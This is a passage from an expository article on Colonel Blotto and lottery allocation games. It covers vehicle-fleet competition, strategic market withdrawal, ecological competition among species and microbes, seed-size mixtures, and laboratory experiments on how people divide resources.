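When charging costs are equal, both companies send about 77% of their cars to the busy region, which also has 77% of the potential revenue. This is nearly the same as Friedman's rule for advertising. As charging in the busy region becomes more expensive, the large company withdraws a greater proportion of its fleet. Both companies eventually leave the region, though Maljkovic and colleagues consider the difference in charging costs required for this unrealistic.

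In the two-region model, the companies never end up with one region each. If they did, each would already serve most of the customers in its own region, so one more car there would mainly take business from its other cars. Its first car in the other region would take business from the other company instead, so at least one company would gain by sending a car there.

This is nearly the opposite of the local monopolies that Boix-Adserà and colleagues had in mind, partly because the model divides customers in proportion to cars. The companies also control their own fleets, so the model leaves out a cycle that could tip a real market toward one company, in which more riders attract more drivers and vice versa.

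Extra cars can also lower a company's profit, because each company must use its whole fleet. If its rival has 1,000 cars and charging costs are 10 and 30, a company earns the most with about 1,743 cars. Beyond that, another car costs more to charge than it earns. A follow-up, *Resource-Splitting Games with Tullock-Based Lossy Contests* (2025), adds the timing of charging within a region. In its simulations, companies earned more when they planned further ahead, because they could better predict changes in demand and charging costs.

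### Announcing a withdrawal

Bob left some battlefields empty because Alice did not know which ones he would give up. A company might instead announce that it is leaving a market. Chandan, Paarporn and colleagues (2022) asked in *The Art of Concession in General Lotto Games* whether such an announcement could ever help the company making it.

With two players, a firm cannot gain by publicly giving up a market. Suppose Alice has 100 units and Bob has 60, and they compete for ten equal markets. Bob wins three on average. If he publicly gives up one market, both players can move the units they would have used there to the other nine. Bob still wins 30% of those nine on average, which is only 2.7 markets.

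The result can change when two companies face a common rival. Suppose a national company competes with one local company in 12 markets and with another in 11 different markets, all of equal value. Each company has a budget of 100. The national company first publicly divides its budget between the two groups of markets, then plays a separate General Lotto game in each group.

The formula for General Lotto payoffs implies that the national company should put its whole budget into the group of 12 markets, where each unit of its budget brings a slightly higher payoff. The local company in that group wins six markets on average, while the other local company keeps all 11 of its markets.

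If the company with 12 markets announces that it will leave two of them, the national company gets those two without spending anything. That leaves ten contested markets in the group, so the group of 11 becomes the better target, and the national company moves its whole budget there.

| | Markets won without the withdrawal | Markets won with the withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Company that withdraws | 6 | 10 |
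| Other local company | 11 | 5.5 |
| National company | 6 | 7.5 |

By giving up two markets, the company that withdraws gains four at the other local company's expense. If it gave up only one, the two groups would be equally attractive, and the national company might not move.

Chandan and colleagues prove that throwing away part of the budget never brings the same benefit. The company's markets stay just as valuable but become easier to win, which attracts the rival. In this example, if the company with 12 markets discarded half its budget, it would win about four markets instead of six.

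A withdrawal works without any agreement between the local companies, which could be useful where competition law forbids rivals to divide up markets. But the national company must believe that the withdrawal is permanent. It would have less reason to move its money elsewhere if the local company could return as soon as it had done so. Network effects or loyal customers would make a return harder, and so make the announcement more believable.

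## Species and ecological niches

Species that live in the same habitat may compete for niches, or ways of living there, such as eating a particular kind of seed. Boix-Adserà and colleagues suggest that this competition may be a Blotto game if each niche can hold only one species. Species don't make decisions as players do, so each part of Borel's game needs a biological replacement.

### What replaces choices and budgets

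In nature, traits spread through inheritance and survival rather than choice. If deep-rooted plants leave more offspring than their shallow-rooted neighbours, and the offspring inherit the trait, deep roots become more common without any plant deciding to grow them in response to its neighbours. Selection acts mainly on differences between individuals, so a trait can spread within a species without helping the species as a whole to win a niche.

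In ecology, the budget represents a trade-off between the ways an organism can use its resources. Energy that a plant puts into roots is not available for leaves, and a cell can make only a limited amount of protein. According to *Population dynamics of generalist and specialist strategies under feast-famine cycles*, laboratory experiments have found trade-offs in microbes' ability to use fructose and galactose, silicon and phosphorus, and nitrogen and phosphorus. Unlike a budget in Borel's game, an organism's resources depend on its past success, since a plant that captures more light has more energy to use the next month.

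Cavailles, Kuzmics and Grube (2025) point out in *Heterogeneous responsiveness to environmental stimuli* that in a mixed strategy, each individual may behave at random, or different individuals may consistently do different things. If the strategy is to compete for a food source 60% of the time, 60% of the population can always compete for it while the other 40% never do.

The Blotto analogy is harder to apply when varied individuals from two species meet in many places. Each species wins some of the encounters, and both remain in the niche. The undivided prize is then a single meal or patch of ground, not the niche itself.

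### Competitive exclusion

In the 1930s the Russian biologist Georgii Gause grew different protozoa together and found that species using similar resources could not coexist. *The Competitive Exclusion Principle* (Hardin, 1960) summed up the idea as "complete competitors cannot coexist". Ecologists often say, more precisely, that the number of species that coexist indefinitely cannot exceed the number of resources that limit their growth.

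The American ecologist David Tilman explained exclusion by the lowest level of a resource on which each species can survive. Suppose two algae need the same nutrient, and both die at a rate of 0.2 a day. When the concentration of the nutrient is c, they grow at these daily rates:

fast alga: c / (4 + c)

frugal alga: 0.6c / (1 + c)

At a nutrient concentration of 10, the fast alga grows at 0.71 a day and the frugal one at 0.55. Both populations increase and use up the nutrient. The fast alga needs a concentration of 1 to replace its losses, but the frugal alga needs only 0.5. Once the frugal alga has brought the concentration down to 0.5, the fast one grows at only 0.11 a day, too slowly to replace its losses, and dies out.

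If the fast alga could survive at 0.51, its competitor's tiny advantage would still be enough to eliminate it, only more slowly. Exclusion resembles the highest-bid rule in this respect, except that the winner is the species that can live on the least, and the contest lasts for many generations.

Species can coexist if different nutrients limit them, but in a steady state there are normally no more species than nutrients. Each surviving species must grow just fast enough to replace its losses. That gives one equation per species, and the unknowns are the nutrient concentrations. Four species living on three nutrients give four equations in three unknowns, which normally have no solution.

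In 1961 the ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson described a conflict with this theory that became known as the paradox of the plankton. Surface water is fairly uniform and, at least in summer, very short of nutrients, so competition should be severe. Yet a hundred or more species of phytoplankton can live together on a handful of nutrients (Posfai, Taillefumier and Wingreen, 2017, *Metabolic Trade-Offs Promote Diversity in a Model Ecosystem*). Possible explanations are that weather and seasons keep changing which species has the advantage, that conditions vary from place to place, or that predators hold down species that would otherwise take over.

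*Competitive Exclusion* (1960), a reply published in Science a few months after Hardin's article, objected to the principle itself. It argued that the usual formulation had little justification and could lead people to neglect important evidence. If two species coexist, an ecologist can always look for some difference between them and conclude that they occupy separate niches. To test a Blotto model, researchers would have to identify the niches before seeing which species survived.

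### Strategies that spread through a population

Biologists often model selection with replicator dynamics, in which strategies that do better than average become commoner. If a fraction x of the population uses a strategy, that fraction changes at the rate

dx/dt = x × (f − F),

where f is the strategy's payoff against the current population and F is the population's average payoff. Nobody in the model needs to understand the game.

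Suppose individuals meet in pairs and each divides 12 units among three equal battlefields. One type plays 2, 4, 6, a second plays 4, 6, 2 and a third plays 6, 2, 4. The second type beats the first on two battlefields out of three. The third beats the second in the same way, and the first beats the third.

If half the population plays 2, 4, 6 and a quarter plays each of the others, the average payoff is 1.5. The type that plays 4, 6, 2 earns 1.625 and spreads, which later gives an advantage to 6, 2, 4. The proportions keep cycling and never settle at the equilibrium among these three types, which is a third each. Each type's share does average a third over a full cycle.

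*The Emergence of League and Sub-League Structure in the Population Lotto Game* (2022) reports that in a relative of the General Lotto game, play tends to move away from equilibrium when players repeatedly switch to their best reply. *Evolutionary dynamics of resource allocation in the Colonel Blotto Game* (Hernández Lahme and Zanette, 2012) instead models a population whose strategies change through imitation and random fluctuations. This process can reach optimal strategies as its steady states, including ones that let players with few resources make the most of them. Whether evolution finds an equilibrium therefore depends on how strategies change, and the result for imitation may not hold for species that inherit their strategies.

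Boix-Adserà and colleagues cite a 2009 paper by Russell Golman and Scott Page for their ecological example. The paper introduced a broader family of General Blotto games. Mazur (2017), in *A Partial Solution to Continuous Blotto*, explains that Golman and Page varied how the resources committed to a battlefield determine its outcome and let the outcomes on different battlefields depend on one another. Such links are common in nature. A water hole may be worth little to an animal that cannot also find food nearby, so winning both may be worth more than the sum of their separate values.

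Golman and Page found that most of their General Blotto games, like Borel's original, have no equilibrium in fixed allocations. But under replicator dynamics, their games could behave more predictably than Borel's. This may be because Borel's rule lets a tiny change in an allocation reverse the result on a battlefield. If the payoff depends on the size of the lead, a small change in the population has a smaller effect, and strategies may change less abruptly.

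Mazur's result suggests how much variation a species would need. It covers games with two players and two battlefields, where the outcome is a polynomial function of the lead. If the highest power in the polynomial is N, there is an equilibrium in which each player uses at most N + 2 allocations. With a cubic function, five types of individual would be enough for a species to play its equilibrium strategy. In Borel's game with three equal battlefields and equal budgets, the even spread of bids requires infinitely many allocations.

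### Microbes with a fixed enzyme budget

Posfai and colleagues model competition among microbes, which need enzymes to take in and process nutrients. Every species has the same enzyme budget per cell, E, and is defined by how it divides that budget among the nutrients. The cells live in well-mixed water, and each nutrient arrives at a steady rate.

If a cell commits an amount a of enzyme to a nutrient that arrives at rate s, and all the cells together commit A, the cell gets

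s × a / A.

This is the lottery rule, with nutrients instead of customers. A cell's growth is the sum of these amounts over all nutrients, and the population grows if that sum exceeds the death rate. Unlike in Borel's game, where winning does not increase a player's budget, a successful species produces more cells and so commits more enzyme in total.

Suppose two nutrients arrive at rates of 56 and 44, and E and the death rate are both 1. Three species can then coexist in many proportions. The table shows two of them.

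| Species | Enzyme for nutrient 1 | Enzyme for nutrient 2 | Population in one steady state | Population in another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 50 | 30 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.8 | 30 | 10 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 20 | 60 |

In both cases, the cells together commit 56 units of enzyme to nutrient 1 and 44 to nutrient 2, so each unit of enzyme brings in one unit of nutrient, whichever nutrient it processes. Since every cell has one unit of enzyme in total, every cell grows just fast enough to replace its losses.

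Three species can coexist on two nutrients, exceeding the usual limit of two species, if they have equal budgets and both nutrients are equally rewarding. Their three equations would normally require different nutrient concentrations, but these conditions make the equations identical. The same reasoning works for any number of species.

The populations also correct themselves. If A rises to 60 and B falls to 20 from the first steady state, too many enzymes compete for nutrient 1. A's growth then falls 5% short of its losses, while B's exceeds its losses by 11%. Specialists in nutrient 1 decline until the balance returns.

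One species again excludes the others if the supply is too uneven. If the nutrients arrive at rates of 90 and 10, even a population of A alone devotes too little enzyme to nutrient 1 to balance the returns. Only A can sustain itself. All three species can survive together only when nutrient 1 makes up between 20% and 80% of the supply, the range set by the two most specialised species.

With three nutrients, Posfai and colleagues represent each species and the nutrient supply as points on a triangle. If the supply falls inside a rubber band stretched around the species' points, every species survives. If it falls outside, at most two do. Removing a single species can therefore drive most of the others to extinction, if the band shrinks enough to leave the supply outside. In simulations where the supply kept changing, the species coexisted if the average supply fell inside the band.

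### When budgets are not equal

The result depends on all the species having the same budget. If C in the example had 1% more enzyme, still divided evenly, B would die out, and C would end up with about 83% of the population and A with the rest. Nutrients are still divided in proportion to enzymes, but a slight advantage compounds over generations until it eliminates a species.

*Spatial ecology of territorial populations* simulated ten species living on two nutrients. In a well-mixed community, any difference in enzyme budgets left only one or two species. When the species occupied separate territories, diversity started lower but rose as their budgets became more unequal.

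*Nutrient levels and trade-offs control diversity in a serial dilution ecosystem* (2019) models microbes that receive their food in batches instead of a steady flow. Here too, the species with the largest enzyme budget becomes more dominant as the batches grow, because its advantage has longer to build up. In the published version, the researchers write that microbes clearly have a limited capacity to make proteins, but that how strict the resulting trade-offs are is uncertain.

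*Mechanisms promoting biodiversity in ecosystems*, a review, notes that without chance events, the model of Posfai and colleagues has the form covered by Robert MacArthur and Richard Levins's proof of competitive exclusion. The exception is exactly equal budgets, which allow any number of species to coexist. Posfai and colleagues found that when they added random births and deaths and the occasional arrival of new species, diversity survived even when budgets differed slightly.

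Diversity also depends on the form of the trade-off. In the basic model, making one more unit of enzyme for one nutrient always means making exactly one unit less for another. *Evolution of diversity in metabolic strategies* let this rate of exchange vary and let the allocations themselves evolve. Very high diversity appeared only when the rate was constant. Otherwise, the number of species did not exceed the number of resources.

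Real trade-offs can still sustain some coexistence. In a long-running laboratory experiment, different types of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* evolved from the same population and coexisted for more than 14,000 generations. Mukherjee, Ealy and colleagues (*Coexisting ecotypes in long-term evolution emerged from interacting trade-offs*, 2023) used experiments and simulations to trace their coexistence to a combination of trade-offs. This supports the idea of a biological budget, but a few coexisting types do not demonstrate the unlimited diversity in the model.

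### Large seeds and small seeds

Competition among seeds for places to grow is closer to Borel's game. A plant can divide its resources into a few large seeds or many small ones. If several seeds land in a spot with room for only one adult, the seedling from the largest seed often has the advantage. In the 1990s the mathematical biologist Stefan Geritz showed that this competition can favour a mixture of seed sizes.

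Suppose seeds land at random, the largest at each site always wins, and seeds below 1 milligram cannot survive. The plants produce an average of 9 milligrams of seed per site. If every seed weighed 9 milligrams, about 37% of sites would receive none, so a plant that instead made nine times as many seeds, each weighing 1 milligram, could take many of the empty sites. But if every seed weighed 1 milligram, a plant with 2-milligram seeds would win nearly everywhere its seeds landed.

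In equilibrium, a seed's chance of winning must be proportional to its weight, as a bid's is in the many-player Blotto game. If L is the average number of seeds per site that are heavier than m milligrams, the chance that none of them lands at a given site is e^(−L). The equilibrium requires

e^(−L) = m/10.

Seeds then weigh between 1 and 10 milligrams. A 10-milligram seed always wins, a 5-milligram seed wins half the time and a 1-milligram seed wins a tenth of the time. The plants spread the total weight evenly over this range, so small seeds are much more common, and half of all seeds weigh less than about 3.2 milligrams. A tenth of the sites receive no seed.

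This mixture of seed sizes could come from single plants that produce seeds of every size, from differences between plants of one species, or from several species with different seeds. The calculation is the same in each case. Only one plant takes each site, but many species can share the habitat because small-seeded species occupy the sites that larger seeds miss. A plant determines the sizes of its seeds, which correspond to bids in the game, but unlike Colonel Blotto it cannot direct them to particular sites, because wind or animals carry them.

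### Many contests without a shared budget

*Species diversity rises exponentially with the number of available resources* (Laan and de Polavieja, 2018) models competition for several resources with the hawk-dove game, a standard model of animal conflict. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk takes a resource worth V. Two doves share it. Two hawks fight, and each gets (V − C)/2 on average, where C is the cost of fighting. If C is greater than V, the population settles with a fraction V/C of hawks, at which point hawks and doves do equally well. With V at 1.5 and C at 2, for example, 75% are hawks.

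In Laan and de Polavieja's version, animals or plants play a separate hawk-dove game for each resource, and a species is a fixed combination of roles, such as hawk for light and dove for nitrogen. With N resources there are 2^N combinations, and all of them can coexist, because the equilibrium fixes only the proportion of hawks in each game. If that proportion is one half in each of two games, the population could consist of equal numbers of all four possible species, or of only the two that play hawk in one game and dove in the other.

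The researchers compared simulations with the number of trees of each species in a Panamanian forest and with a count of Mediterranean plankton. They used eight games for the forest, the fewest that could produce its roughly 200 species. Of the four models compared, theirs fitted the plankton best and one in which species do not differ in fitness fitted the trees best, but all four performed similarly. Abundance data alone therefore cannot show that the species were playing this game.

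A second comparison used forests in Ecuador and Peru, 1,400 kilometres apart. The abundances of 254 shared tree species in the two forests had a correlation of 0.83. Pairs of simulated ecosystems with the same payoffs but different starting populations had an average correlation of 0.75, and about a fifth of the pairs reached 0.83 or more.

The model has many simultaneous contests, but it lacks the shared budget that links the battlefields in a Blotto game. A species can be a hawk for every resource, and fighting for light does not weaken it in the contest for nitrogen. Coexistence also depends on the payoffs from the separate games adding up almost exactly. When Laan and de Polavieja changed the payoffs slightly, diversity slowly collapsed unless something else, such as a disease specific to each species, stopped common species from growing further.

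### Animals that share their food

Many animals divide a food source instead of fighting over all of it. Suppose 30 birds feed at two ponds, one yielding 20 fish an hour and the other 10. If 20 birds go to the richer pond and 10 to the poorer one, each bird gets one fish an hour, and any bird that switched would get less. Ecologists call this pattern the ideal free distribution because they assume that the animals know where the food is and are free to go there.

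The enter-or-not version of the Blotto game gives nearly the same result when many players may each enter one battlefield. The birds at a pond share its fish, whereas in Borel's game the winner of a battlefield takes all of it. The same would be true of a pond if one bird could drive all the others away.

Cavailles and colleagues extended the model to a food source whose supply varies. Suppose one pond always has the same amount of fish, while another has half as much on bad days and twice as much on good days. If checking the second pond takes almost no effort, a third of a large population of birds always goes to the steady pond, a third always goes to the variable one and a third checks before choosing. All the birds then eat equally well each day. Small differences between individuals could decide which birds take which role, which may help explain why animals of the same species consistently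 differ in how they respond to their surroundings.

The ideal free distribution is less certain to last when several species compete. Frølich and Thygesen (2022), in *Population games with instantaneous behavior and the Rosenzweig–MacArthur model*, note that it is evolutionarily stable for one species but not necessarily for several, even if each animal does the best it can.

### The search for a Blotto game in nature

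No published study appears to have fitted a Blotto game to ecological data. *Colonel Blotto Game* (Erat, 2024) describes cheetahs that divide their hunting energy among several places. The cheetah that spends the most energy in a place catches the gazelle there. The example is hypothetical and illustrates a mathematical model in which players can reach only some of the battlefields.

A proper test would need to measure what each species commits to every niche, including the ones it fails to win. Researchers would also have to show that effort in one niche reduces effort in another, and that a small lead wins the whole niche. Removing species could help separate the competing explanations. Posfai and colleagues propose removing microbes one at a time to see whether the others depend on them. Laan and de Polavieja's model makes the unusual prediction that if the removed species returns in small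 numbers after the others have had time to settle, it will decline, as it did in all 600 of their simulations.

The nearest biological application is to competition between motor neurons. At birth, several motor neurons connect to each muscle fibre, and they compete until only one remains connected. *Blotto Games with Costly Winnings* grew out of earlier work that modelled this as a contest between groups of neurons with high and low activation thresholds, fought one fibre at a time. The winning neuron takes the whole fibre but has to maintain it, which leaves fewer resources for the next contest.

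## Laboratory tests of the game

Researchers who study real companies, parties or species seldom know every player's budget, each battlefield's value and how spending decides the winner. If players don't behave as a Blotto model predicts, they may be playing badly, or the model may have the wrong rules. In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the rules and records every bid, including the losing ones, so it is easier to tell how well people play.

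### The highest-bid and lottery rules compared

In *An Experimental Investigation of Colonel Blotto Games* (Chowdhury, Kovenock and Sheremeta, 2011), 128 students at Purdue University competed in pairs for eight equally valuable boxes. One student in each pair had 200 tokens per round and the other had 120. They played 15 rounds under the highest-bid rule and 15 under the lottery rule, and earned about $25 on average.

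These budgets are in the same proportion as Alice's 100 and Bob's 60, so the equilibrium under the highest-bid rule has the same form. Bids range from 0 to 50, and the weaker player leaves any given box empty 40% of the time. In the equilibrium under the lottery rule, both players divide their tokens evenly, with the stronger player putting 25 in each box and the weaker player 15. The table compares each player's predicted share of boxes with the share they won.

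| | Highest-bid rule, predicted | Highest-bid rule, observed | Lottery rule, predicted | Lottery rule, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger player | 70% | 71% | 62.5% | 64% |
| Weaker player | 30% | 29% | 37.5% | 36% |

The bids also roughly followed the equilibrium pattern. Under the highest-bid rule, weaker players often left boxes empty, stronger players usually put something in every box, and only 0.5% of bids were above 50. However, both types of player chose very low and moderately high amounts more often than they would in equilibrium. Under the lottery rule, bids centred on the equilibrium amounts, 25 for stronger players and 15 for weaker ones. But even in the last five rounds, only 43% of the stronger players' bids and 37% of the weaker players' bids matched those amounts exactly.

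One likely reason is that mistakes cost little under the lottery rule. Suppose a weaker player bids 10 on four boxes and 20 on the other four, against a rival who bids 25 on each. The weaker player wins 2.92 boxes per round on average, compared with 3 from bidding 15 on every box. At the experiment's exchange rate, the difference was worth two cents.

The close match in winnings doesn't prove that both players used equilibrium strategies. Under the highest-bid rule, a weaker player whose rival plays the equilibrium strategy wins 30% of the boxes with almost any allocation. But serious mistakes could have changed the result. For example, if the stronger player always bid 25 per box, the weaker one could win half the boxes by bidding slightly more on four of them.

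### Repeated bids and favourite boxes

The students were worse at being unpredictable. In half the sessions, the computer paired them with a new rival at random each round, and in the other half they kept the same rival throughout. The table shows how often a bid under the highest-bid rule exactly matched the player's previous bid on that box. For comparison, the last column gives the figures for players who draw new equilibrium bids each round.

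| | Changing rivals | Same rival | New equilibrium bids each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger player | 52% | 18% | About 1% |
| Weaker player | 36% | 24% | About 16% |

The weaker player's equilibrium figure is higher because a player who leaves a box empty 40% of the time will leave it empty twice in a row 16% of the time.

Students who faced changing rivals also tended to bid more on a box they had just won. Chowdhury and colleagues found no such tendency among students who kept the same rival. Repeating bids did not reduce earnings against changing rivals, who had little chance to notice a pattern. Against the same rival, students who varied their bids more from round to round earned more, up to a point. People evidently randomise better when a rival can exploit their habits. Large companies and parties often face the same rivals for years, so the sessions with the same rival probably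 resemble their situation more closely.

The students also favoured boxes near the start of the row, though all eight were worth the same. Under the highest-bid rule, stronger players put an average of 26.2 tokens in the first box and 22.3 in the last, while weaker players put in 16.2 and 12.0. Chowdhury and colleagues suspected that people who write from left to right might notice the boxes on the left more, but found no link with the students' languages. The preference may instead have arisen because the cursor always started in the first box.

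### When weaker players give up battlefields

Avrahami and Kareev (2009), in *Do the Weak Stand a Chance?*, tested whether 144 people would adjust to being stronger or weaker than a rival. Each player divided resources among several boxes. The experimenters then opened one box from each player and compared the contents. Both weak and strong players adjusted their allocations to their relative strength. Chowdhury and colleagues report that the weaker players left boxes empty, as weaker players also did in Chowdhury and colleagues' own experiment. Because it did not matter which boxes a player left empty, the experiment tested the decision to concentrate resources without requiring players to guess where a rival would be weak.

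*Age-related differences in strategic competition* (Horn, Avrahami and colleagues, 2021) used a similar game to compare adults aged 19 to 35 with adults aged 65 to 81. Players divided 48 or 96 points among four fields, and the computer picked one field at random. Whoever had more points there won 20 euro cents. A player with 48 points facing one with 96 should leave half of the fields empty on average, and can expect to win a quarter of the rounds.

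Players with 48 points left more fields empty against a rival with 96 than against one who also had 48, so they were responding to relative strength and not just to having few points. Younger players in the weaker position left slightly less than half of the fields empty, and older ones left considerably fewer empty.

When people played against their own age group, the weaker players won 27% of rounds among the young and 25% among the old, neither significantly different from the prediction. The older weaker players made larger mistakes, but so did their stronger opponents, who left more fields empty than younger stronger players did. A second study, which paired each older adult with younger ones, showed the effect of those mistakes:

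| Budgets (younger against older) | Younger player wins | Older player wins |
|---|---|---|
| 48 against 48 | 56% | 44% |
| 96 against 96 | 52% | 48% |
| 48 against 96 | 26% | 74% |
| 96 against 48 | 78% | 22% |

The difference was not statistically significant when both players had 96 points. Overall, age explained only about 3% of the variation in how many fields people left empty, while the two players' budgets explained about 30%. People with better numerical and reasoning skills tended to leave more fields empty when they were weaker and fewer when they were stronger.

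### Reasoning one step ahead

Arad and Rubinstein (2012), in *Multi-dimensional iterative reasoning in action*, ran online tournaments for 4,605 students in 25 countries and 1,928 readers of Calcalist, an Israeli business newspaper. Each person played only once, dividing 120 troops among six equal battlefields, so they could not learn from earlier rounds. The side with more troops won each battlefield, and ties counted as losses for both sides. Each allocation faced every other one in the same tournament. The players received no money, but the organisers announced the names of the top three.

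There are about 235 million possible allocations, too many to compare. Arad and Rubinstein suggest that people instead decide on one feature at a time, such as how many battlefields to contest seriously. The obvious starting point is 20 troops on each battlefield. A player who expects this can put 24 on five battlefields and win all five, and a player who expects that response can put 30 on four. Players can reason in the same way about battlefields they have nearly abandoned, where one soldier beats none and two beat one.

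The winning allocation was 31, 31, 31, 23, 2 and 2, in some order. It beats several popular choices by small margins. The table gives its average score when the battlefields are in random order.

| Opponent's allocation | Battlefields the winning allocation takes |
|---|---|
| 20 on all six | 4 |
| 30 on four | 4 |
| 24 on five | 3.5 |
| 40 on three | 3 |

The tournament winner's allocation would do no better than an even split against a rival playing an equilibrium strategy. Ewerhart and Kaźmierowski (2024), in *An Equilibrium Analysis of the Arad-Rubinstein Game*, found an equilibrium in which each player sorts the battlefields into three pairs and splits 40 troops at random within each pair, so that each battlefield is equally likely to receive any number from 0 to 40. Every allocation with no more than 40 troops on any battlefield wins an average of 120/41 battlefields, or about 2.93,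 against this strategy. The winner therefore succeeded by anticipating how other people would reason.

Ewerhart and Kaźmierowski also proved that every such allocation belongs to some equilibrium, so an experimenter can rarely tell from a single choice whether someone is playing badly. They ruled out only the allocations that put resources on one or two battlefields.

To get a more specific prediction, the researchers simulated players who repeatedly chose the best reply to past play, for 50 million rounds. The even split became the most common allocation, as it was in the tournaments. Eight of the nine most popular choices in the tournaments were among the simulation's top 30. The exception put all 120 troops on one battlefield, so it could never win more than one. The tournament's winning allocation ranked only 272nd. The simulation ignored the order of the battlefields, so it cannot show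 whether people favour particular ones.

### Winning the most value or a majority

Duffy and Matros (2017), in *Stochastic asymmetric Blotto games*, tested whether 144 students at the University of Pittsburgh would bid differently when trying to maximize the total value of their prizes than when trying to win a majority of that value. Students competed one-on-one for four prizes under the lottery rule, with 120 tokens each. They earned the total value of the prizes they won in 20 of the rounds, while in another 20, whoever won more than half of the total value took everything.

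In one version, the prizes were worth 35, 30, 25 and 10. Any two of the three larger prizes make up a majority of the total value, so the smallest never affects the result and the others matter equally. In equilibrium, players who want a majority therefore bid 40 on each of the larger prizes and nothing on the smallest.

In the other version, the prizes were worth 45, 25, 20 and 10. A player gets a majority by winning the largest prize and any other, or by winning all three smaller ones. If each prize is equally likely to go to either player, the majority depends on who wins the largest prize three quarters of the time, and on who wins any given smaller prize a quarter of the time. Players who want a majority should therefore bid three times as much on the largest prize as on each of the others. If they want the greatest total value instead, they should bid in proportion to each prize's value,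 as Friedman's advertisers do.

| Prize | Predicted bid for total value | Average bid | Predicted bid for a majority | Average bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *First version* | | | | |
| 35 | 42 | 44.6 | 40 | 34.7 |
| 30 | 36 | 39.7 | 40 | 45.1 |
| 25 | 30 | 27.7 | 40 | 35.9 |
| 10 | 12 | 8.0 | 0 | 4.3 |
| *Second version* | | | | |
| 45 | 54 | 60.1 | 60 | 58.9 |
| 25 | 30 | 31.8 | 20 | 22.7 |
| 20 | 24 | 19.1 | 20 | 19.4 |
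| 10 | 12 | 9.0 | 20 | 18.9 |

The clearest comparison is for the prize worth 10, on which students who wanted a majority bid an average of 4.3 tokens when winning it could not affect the result and 18.9 when it could. Many of the other averages differed significantly from the predictions, but the equilibrium allocation was still the best reply to them.

Individual students' bids were further from equilibrium than the average bids. In the first version, students trying to win a majority still bid something on the useless prize 57% of the time. Bids were closer to equilibrium when students were trying to win the greatest total value, probably because proportions are easier to work out than the chance that a prize decides the majority. With four prizes, students could grasp the difference between the two aims, but the calculation is much harder for a presidential campaign with 51 contests of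 different sizes.

Position also affected bids in the first version, where students bid nearly five tokens more on the largest prize when it came last in the list than when it came first. Chowdhury and colleagues' students had favoured the first boxes, so a general preference for whatever comes first cannot explain both results. Duffy and Matros suggest that their students were saving tokens for later prizes.

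### The lack of experiments with more players

All these experiments had two players at a time. Arad and Rubinstein's tournaments had thousands of entrants, but the organisers scored each pair of allocations separately. *Majoritarian Blotto contests with asymmetric battlefields* (Montero, Possajennikov and colleagues, 2016) also used two players, who competed for a majority under the highest-bid rule. Duffy and Matros's 2017 survey of earlier experiments mentions none with three or more players.

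These results therefore cannot show whether people follow the many-player equilibrium that Boix-Adserà and colleagues found, or the one Myerson used to model candidates' promises. An experiment could test this by changing only the number of players. With equal budgets, very small bids should become much more common as the number of players grows.

### From students to parties and companies

An experiment that imposes the highest-bid rule can show how people tend to spend under it, but not whether drug patents or elections follow it. The results still help researchers interpret real spending. For instance, students facing changing rivals repeated many of their bids even under the highest-bid rule. Drug companies' steady spending, which seemed to fit the lottery rule better, could therefore also be a habit.

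The laboratory games also leave out much of what matters in the five applications. Students could not save their tokens for something else the way a company can save money. No box favoured one player from the start the way a safe state favours one party.

Horn and colleagues report that Avrahami, Kareev and colleagues (2014), in *Allocation of resources in asymmetric competitions*, found that describing the game differently to university students changed how they divided their resources but not how often they won.

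Parties and companies have more money at stake than students, and they can hire experts to plan their spending. But the students in Chowdhury and colleagues' experiment had the advantage of seeing their rival's whole allocation, and exactly what they themselves had won, after every round. A company may never learn what its rivals spent on a failed drug, or how many sales its own advertising produced.
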